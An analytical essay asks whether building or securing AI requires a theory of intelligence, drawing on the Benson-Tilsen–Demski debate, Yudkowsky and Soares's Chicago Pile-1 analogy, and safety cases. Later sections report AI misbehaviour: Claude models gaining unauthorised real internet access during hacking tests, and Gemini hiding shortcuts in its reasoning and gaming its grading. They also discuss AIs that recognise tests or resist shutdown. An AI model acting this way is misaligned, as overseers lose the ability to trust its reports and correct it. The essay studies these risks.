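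Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had pointed out to Benson-Tilsen that things that grow often succeed unless something stops them. Animal breeders get faster horses and woollier sheep without understanding how the animals work inside. Benson-Tilsen accepted this but thought it had little to do with AGI, because breeders choose among animals that evolution has already made to work, whereas a neural network starts as random numbers. He wrote that he would expect AGI considerably sooner if AI developers were mixing and altering copies of human brains.

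This is the argument from pre-existing machinery again, and it is a good reply to anyone who treats breeding as proof that AGI will be easy. It also raises a difficult question for Benson-Tilsen, because developers have an enormous amount of human writing as well as random numbers.

### Is human writing the yeast?

Existing text saves AI developers a lot of work, much as yeast does for a brewer. It already contains grammar, facts, proofs and computer programs, so developers do not have to put these into a network by hand. The comparison is limited because yeast ferments by itself, whereas developers must train a network before it can use the text.

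Benson-Tilsen took up the point in a 2025 debate with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, published as *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. He noted that mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to it, so a network trained on their papers doesn't see how they think. If he is right, text is more like the wine than the yeast, because it is the product of thinking rather than the process. He thought language models had improved so fast mainly because they were absorbing what people already knew, and that progress from this source would end once they had absorbed it.

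Demski agreed that copying human text would take a model only as far as what people can write, but he described two later methods that raise the limit. With human feedback, people compare a model's answers and train it to produce the kind they prefer, so the limit becomes what people can recognise as good. With automatic checking, the model tries many chains of reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can test, and developers train it on the ones that succeed. The limit then becomes what can be tested, which may be far beyond what any person can do.

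By 2017, AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had already done this in games, becoming stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay mentions it as a real success, though he thinks children's play and natural selection involve much richer kinds of practice. So human writing may be most useful for first getting a model to the point where its attempts are worth checking.

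The two men also disagreed about how much the bridge argument proves. Benson-Tilsen said that computer chips don't happen to contain the ideas behind intelligence, just as piles of steel don't happen to be bridges. Demski answered that bridges become much more likely when people are trying to build them, and that Benson-Tilsen's reasoning would have implied that real bridges were a long way off. He also thought AI was an easy field to make progress in because researchers can see whether something works and, if a model is bad at a task, keep trying things until it improves.

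Benson-Tilsen's best reply was that if the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, it doesn't follow that a team of horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but only because people invented engines. He expected AI to keep improving in the same way, through ideas that nobody had thought of yet.

### Evolution managed without understanding

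On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give natural selection as a counterexample to the idea that AGI requires a theory of intelligence. They add that gradient descent has already taken the field a long way without one.

Evolution is hard to fault as a counterexample to the claim that producing intelligence strictly requires understanding it. It is less useful for judging whether AI developers will succeed, because natural selection operated for billions of years across an entire planet. In the search model's terms, evolution shows that a working recipe exists and that blind search can find it, given enough trials.

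Others have tried to estimate how many trials that would take. Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra, who both study the future of AI, have argued that computers will eventually be powerful enough to run a very large simulated evolution. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees but expects early attempts to produce almost nothing. The simulated creatures would probably not get far beyond the abilities their programmers built in, and a shortcut that saved computing power might remove something essential.

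In the 2025 debate he added that evolution selects on whole lifetimes. A mutation that slightly changes how a brain develops over twenty years can spread if the adult does better, whereas AI developers mostly train and test their systems on short tasks. He therefore expected AI to be strangely uneven. On the other hand, natural selection acts only through which animals leave descendants, while gradient descent calculates a useful direction in which to adjust every weight. Benson-Tilsen himself expects people to make AGI about a million times faster than evolution produced human intelligence.

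### How the predictions have fared

Demski wrote in 2025 that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, it typically produced a plausible argument with a basic logical mistake. Newer models made mistakes that were harder to spot, and the best systems were already starting to avoid such mistakes.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. That score is enough for a gold medal, and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Two months earlier DeepMind had described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and a computer scores each version. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969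 method needs. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that neural networks do a wide range of tasks better than people, though no unified theory explains why.

Yudkowsky's rule was that an idea won't work until you know it will. The rule has clearly failed, at least for systems as capable as today's. Nobody in 2017 could have explained why training a network to predict text would be a step towards proving theorems.

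Benson-Tilsen's predictions are harder to judge. He had listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

| Prediction | Evidence from these results |
|---|---|
| They won't invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting | They don't test this, because people set the problems |
| They won't do insightful science on their own | AlphaEvolve's method is new mathematics, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring program |
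| They won't match the models of the time with 300 times less training data | The mathematical results have no bearing on this |

On data, Demski had cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen replied that they were still much worse than current models.

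AI might also help supply the missing ideas about AI. Demski expected that once models did the laborious parts of research, engineers would have more time to think and would find new methods faster. Benson-Tilsen thought this unlikely to more than double the speed of the research that matters. He wrote that most people never have the kind of idea he means, so extra free time wouldn't produce many more. AlphaEvolve gives Demski some support, because it found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Google's models. DeepMind reported that this cut the training time by about 1%.

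All these successes came on problems with checkable answers. Demski's account of training would predict this, since a computer can count multiplications instantly but nobody can check a new concept that way. The pattern also fits Benson-Tilsen's expectation of uneven abilities.

Benson-Tilsen was at least partly right that more ideas were needed. Training on checkable problems was a major change when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, and models that only imitated text would probably not have reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad. But people found this method within a few years by building on what they had, and they didn't need a deep theory of intelligence. People still disagree about how many more such ideas AGI needs. In the 2025 debate, Benson-Tilsen gave the AI companies' approach less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030 and quoted Demski's figure as 60%.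 A figure below 4% is hard to defend, since people had already found two methods in four years that raised the limit on what models could learn.

### Will there be a theory of deep learning?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether anyone will ever explain how deep learning systems do what they do. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, thinks no one will ever fully explain the most important abilities of large language models (LLMs). Cheng's argument compares LLMs with the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which programmers built by interviewing experts and turning their answers into if-then rules. These systems worked only in narrow areas. Cheng argues that if people could fully explain an LLM, they could write the explanation as readable rules, which would amount to an expert system. Since expert systems are weaker than LLMs, Cheng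 concludes that a full explanation is impossible and that the abilities worth having are the ones nobody can write down.

Cheng's history is fair, and it supports the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". The logic is much weaker. The expert systems of the 1980s were worse than LLMs, but this doesn't show that every possible set of rules must be worse. Cheng also says that language and mathematics are too discrete to capture variables that continuously affect each other, but physicists have used calculus to do this since Newton worked out the orbits of the planets. And an explanation doesn't have to list rules for every case. Carnot, for example, could state the limit on a steam engine's efficiency without following individual molecules of steam.

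The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock is a small counterexample. Its valuable ability was adding pairs of numbers it had never seen, and Nanda's team explained how it did this. But people already understood addition, and nobody has given a similar account of how a model writes a good essay.

Simon and colleagues expect a theory to come and to look like physics. They call it "learning mechanics". It would predict overall quantities, such as a network's error during training, and leave the individual weights alone. One of their best examples concerns how sharply the error curves around the current weights. For a simple bowl-shaped error of ½*sw*², where *s* is the curvature, the slope is *sw*, so a step of size η changes the weight to:

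w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

If *s* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and the error grows without limit. With a step size of 0.1, that happens at any curvature above 20. In 2021 researchers found that in real networks the curvature tends to climb to about 2/η and hover there, yet the error doesn't grow without limit. Others soon worked out that the curvature stops climbing because the weights begin to swing back and forth, which pushes the network towards a flatter region. Why the curvature climbs is still unclear for realistic networks.

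This is progress from measuring a regularity towards explaining it, but it concerns training and is a long way from explaining how a model proves a theorem. Writing more than eight years after Rahimi's speech, Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in everyday work and that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". They also doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expect the breakthroughs to come from scientists who work with AI.

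The most ambitious kind of explanation, a complete account of what a trained network does, is still at an early stage. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has collected very small networks trained on simple tasks. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three that the group has studied, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The group fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

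## Whether making AI safe needs understanding that building it did not

Companies have built AI models that nobody can fully explain, so building AI evidently doesn't require understanding how it works. Some of the people most worried about AI accept this and argue that safety is different. They think people are building AI much as they once made wine, but that keeping a very powerful AI safe would take the kind of mastery physicists had over the first reactor and the first bombs.

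Yudkowsky made the comparison on Twitter, in reply to someone who had remarked that the first nuclear weapons worked the first time even though their makers could do no experiments. He said the makers could precisely predict the result and each step on the way to it, whereas the makers of AGI have nothing close to that mastery and a much harder problem. Both remarks exaggerate the physicists' situation. Los Alamos did many experiments, and its staff bet on the yield of the Trinity test, with guesses ranging from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, which he chose because it was the last bet left.

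### What Fermi could predict

Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller version in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. It describes the reactor that Fermi's group started in December 1942, beginning with how unsafe the project looked. Young men waiting for their army call-up had stacked 330 tonnes of graphite and about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. The reactor had no containment building, and Arthur Compton had not asked the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse.

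Yudkowsky and Soares think the pile did no harm because Fermi knew what it would do. Before the last control rod came out by another twelve inches, he announced that the radioactivity would climb and not level off. It doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings:

2¹⁴ ≈ 16,000

Fermi shut the pile down after running it at a multiplication factor of about 1.0006. At about 1.0065, the reaction would no longer have depended on delayed neutrons and would have grown too fast for anyone to control. Fermi knew roughly where that point was and went less than a tenth of the way to it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that inspectors and rule books would have been little use to people who didn't know the physics, and that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model the pile.

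They argue that understanding was necessary for the experiment's safety but didn't guarantee it. They say that Fermi could have been wrong, and they mention Castle Bravo, whose designers had a good theory and still got the yield badly wrong. The argument is convincing for a chain reaction, because a pile just below the threshold gives a builder who doesn't know the theory no warning of what happens above it.

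It is less clear that AI has such a threshold. The tale includes an imaginary argument between two people who don't understand the pile. Salviati notices that the bricks make each other warmer and infers that the process might get out of control. The other replies that scientists can't agree on where the danger begins, so there is no reason to stop. Salviati answers that their disagreement is a reason to worry more. His answer is sensible if there is some evidence of a self-reinforcing process, as there was with the bricks. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that helps its developers build better models.

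### Alchemy and chemistry

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that AI today looks more like alchemy than chemistry, and argue that its developers don't know enough to be safe. Rahimi had used the word "alchemy" to complain about careless methods. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* defends Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that a "chemistry" of AI is possible. Much the same genes produced brains that could chip handaxes and brains that could design nuclear reactors. They take this as a sign that intelligence has some general principles, since otherwise people would have needed a separate adaptation for each task. They also point to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers wrote it by hand, and people understand all the principles it used.

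They admit that language models might remain hard to understand even after decades of study. So the science they hope for might explain intelligence in general without explaining the AI that companies sell.

Alchemy is a better analogy for making AI safe than for building it. Alchemists never made gold, whereas AI companies often get the abilities they are after. But alchemists heated mercury for years with no theory they could have used to predict that the fumes were harmful.

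### Soares's three obstacles

Soares had set out much of the argument in October 2023, in *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He writes that AI used to be a science, because early researchers were trying to work out how thinking works. They failed, and engineers got further by training huge networks on huge amounts of data. He thinks that without a science of artificial minds, there is little hope of aligning a smarter-than-human AI, which means making its goals and behaviour match what its makers intend. He expects such an AI to care about things that only happened to accompany good scores in training. He compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who want things like ice cream.

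The first obstacle is that understanding AI better would also help people make it more powerful, and probably sooner than it would help them make it safe. Soares expects the inside of a network to be a mess, and he expects anyone who untangles it to notice ways to make it work better. He has the same worry about asking AIs to do alignment research, because he thinks they will be able to speed up other AI research long before they can help with alignment. Deep learning theory gives him some support, since its rule for carrying the best step size from a small network to a large one makes big models cheaper to train without making them safer.

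One commenter on the essay replied that the two goals need different kinds of understanding. Developers need to predict a network's broad behaviour to get it to behave well in new situations, but they would need to follow its calculations in detail to rewrite it as an efficient machine. Research on boiler explosions was closer to the first kind, since it showed owners the dangers without giving them a more powerful engine.

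Soares's second obstacle is that regulators couldn't tell a real solution from a false one. If several teams each had a theory of how AI works that had made surprising, correct predictions, regulators could listen to the scientists and decide who should go ahead. Instead, he expects them to hear one company say that its AI rarely uses bad language, another that its AI can't deceive people yet, and a third that its AIs will report each other. Regulators who don't know what is missing will find it hard to keep refusing permission.

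This description still looks fair three years later. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. The Royal Navy had a similar problem with scurvy in the 18th century, when respected people supported lemons, malt and acid as remedies.

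The third obstacle is that a theory has to work the first time it matters. Soares imagines testing whether Bob would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still throw him out. Once he commands the army, he has options he never had in the test. An AI that could take control would be in a similar position, and researchers would need a theory of how it thinks to predict what it would do then from its behaviour in the laboratory.

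Even very good theories can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicted almost everything astronomers saw for two centuries, but it would be badly wrong for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Soares therefore recommends stopping and looking for another route, such as copying human minds into computers, and his second choice is to make AI a science again.

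### One try or many

Demski gave the clearest account of why safety might need more understanding than building does. At his 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an audience member brought up the "whack-a-mole" argument, often made by people who worry about AI, that developers can't make it safe by fixing one danger at a time because they will eventually miss one. The audience member thought the same should apply to building AGI, because unforeseen shortcomings would keep appearing until somebody understood intelligence properly.

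Demski disagreed. A company that overlooks a shortcoming gets a disappointing model and can keep trying, but if it overlooks a danger in a superintelligent AI, the mistake may kill the people who would have corrected it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI has 20 possible problems, and its developers have a 95% chance of spotting each one in advance. If the problems are independent, the chance of spotting them all is:

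0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Developers who can retry will miss one problem on average, see something go wrong and fix it. If any missed problem is fatal, equally skilled developers face a 64% chance of disaster. To reduce that to 1%, they would need about a 99.95% chance of spotting each problem.

The argument holds only if the first serious failure is irrecoverable. Most failures aren't, because people can switch the system off and repair it. The AI would have to be able to stop them, and actually do so. Another commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that the Go program KataGo plays extremely well but doesn't resist being turned off, so great ability in one area does not make a system uncontrollable. The reply was that nobody has yet seen an AI with enough general ability to settle the question.

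Some commenters also objected to the ice cream example. They argued that people like ice cream because they have eaten and enjoyed it, and that this is closer to how developers train an AI than natural selection is. If so, training may shape an AI's goals more directly than Soares thinks.

Demski's argument also needs weaker systems to teach developers too little. Suppose 18 of the 20 problems show up first in models that are too weak to do lasting harm. Developers can then find and fix those by trial and error, and only two are left to spot in advance:

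0.95² ≈ 0.90

A 10% chance of killing everyone would still be appalling, but it is far below 64%. Bob's case is the reason to think the worst problems will be among the last two, because a weak model has no real chance to take control, so we can't observe what it would do if it had one.

### What tests and incidents can teach

Shankar Sivarajan, a commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, thought it odd to say that AI became less scientific once researchers had working AI to study. Sivarajan compared this to saying that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people began building aeroplanes.

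Another commenter disputed an argument for putting safety first, which holds that the Wright brothers succeeded because they learned to steer before adding an engine, while their rivals added engines and crashed. According to the commenter, the brothers spent most of their effort on making gliders fly better, and solved the control problem quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on.

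The history is more mixed than either version. The Wrights tested their method of control on a kite in 1899, two years before they discovered how bad their figures for lift were, but they didn't get the controls right until the 1902 glider. They needed a machine that flew well to learn how to steer it. They could learn this way because a low-speed crash onto sand was usually survivable. The example therefore supports learning by trial and error with today's models, but not with an AI whose first serious failure would leave no chance to try again.

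People have often made technology safer by learning from tests and accidents. Steamboat inspectors used pressure tests to find weak boilers, though they could not explain every explosion. AI developers have far more data than the inspectors did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which versions of its AI model, Claude, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had mistakenly left it connected to the real internet.

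Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August 2026 while collecting more transcripts for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

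Nobody needed a theory of intelligence to do this, and it shows how much developers can learn from failures that do limited harm. But the first search missed an incident that was already months old, and the wider one worked because internet access leaves traces, such as web addresses, that a computer can search for. The wider search also relied on Claude to report accurately on Claude. The incidents had some effect on the companies. Cotra writes that both Anthropic and OpenAI then reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

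Quick correction can also make up for poor prediction. A cyclist stays upright by constantly making small adjustments, without being able to predict the bicycle's path. If an AI's misbehaviour develops slowly and visibly, and people can stop it, they may not need to predict it very well. Soares worries about an AI that would hide what it was doing until people could no longer correct it.

Developers can use measured regularities too. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-related traits of the company's Gemini models seem to come from the initial training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from examples of good answers. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results, seem to contribute little. This helps the team decide where to work on safety, even though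 it doesn't explain how the traits work. But the team had expected a different result, and it warns that the finding may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

### The shortcuts that Gemini stopped mentioning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google damaged this source of evidence. Google was penalising the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing a task properly, and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

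The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, although on its own it would have suggested that the penalty was working. Gradient descent strengthens whatever scores better, and leaving a shortcut unmentioned now scored better than mentioning it. A cassava cook who removed the bitter taste but not the cyanide would have made the same kind of mistake.

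The episode gives both sides some evidence. Google discovered the problem by measuring it, and cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025, so the effect seems fairly dependable, and a company can avoid such penalties without knowing how the model thinks. However, Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it had another way to detect them. If a model were hiding something that developers had no other way to check, its reasoning would just look cleaner.

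Google also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted, and it did not. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading. Such low-stakes trials are useful, but an AI that recognised the test might behave well for the same reason as Bob.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Worden argues in *AI and World Models* (2026) that a valid safety case requires a tractable theory of the device, meaning one simple enough for people to reason with. He says engineers test a device mainly to check their theory of it, then use the theory to predict what the device will do in all the cases they haven't tested.

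He gives the example of a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but no rule connects the entries, so the next answer could be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because its designers can show that its method works for any pair of numbers. A theory can also rule out whole groups of dangers. For example, the safety case for a steam locomotive doesn't need to cover beaches, because locomotives very rarely leave the rails.

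Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table. The only theory of it is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to use that list is to run the network. He says this will always be true, even if a superintelligence studies the problem.

Worden's claim is too strong. The small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock was also just a list of weights until Nanda's team found a much shorter description of what it did. Worden is also wrong that engineers have always understood the devices they make. Early locomotives ran on high-pressure steam before anyone could properly explain why boilers exploded.

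Tests without a theory can also show more than he allows. Suppose that 2.5% of the entries in the table are wrong, and someone tests 120 entries chosen at random. The chance that all of them are right is:

(1 − 0.025)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 120 passes are good evidence that fewer than about one entry in 40 is wrong, even if the table has no pattern. About three million passes would be equally good evidence that fewer than one in a million is wrong. Worden is right that no such test could show that the whole table is correct, but for most purposes people don't need every entry to be correct.

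The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. It fails if attackers search for the wrong entries, or if an AI behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. An error rate of one in a million is also far too high if a single error could be irrecoverable and the AI does millions of tasks a day. Worden's argument is therefore weak for an AI that recommends films and much stronger for the kind that Soares and Demski fear.

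Worden suggests enclosing the network in a guardrail, a separate system that people do understand and that can block anything harmful. The safety case would then depend on the guardrail, regardless of what the network did inside it. The 1946 report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere used similar worst-case reasoning.

A guardrail for AI would be much harder to build. To decide what to block, it would have to predict how an AI's actions would affect people and institutions as well as physical objects. Worden wants to build this part from conventional software or explicit rules, so that people can prove things about it. Programmers would then need to write a workable model of human society, and the expert systems of the 1980s struggled with far narrower subjects.

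Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what evidence of safety a developer can offer without a theory of its models. It claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. To support this, the company cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. It acknowledges that the relevant traits might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, either of which would make past experience a poor guide.

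METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

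Their conclusion shows that people can sometimes judge a system safe without understanding it, because a system that can't do much harm is safe whatever its goals are. But this reason weakens as models become more capable. It also means that the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that the safeguards work. Similarly, the Navy's lime juice seemed to prevent scurvy as long as voyages were short.

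A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November and drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. It covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, the field's closest parallel to Salviati's self-warming bricks. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but more than three months after the date under review, it could say only that it was plausible the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Fermi's group, by contrast, had predicted when their pile would reach its threshold.
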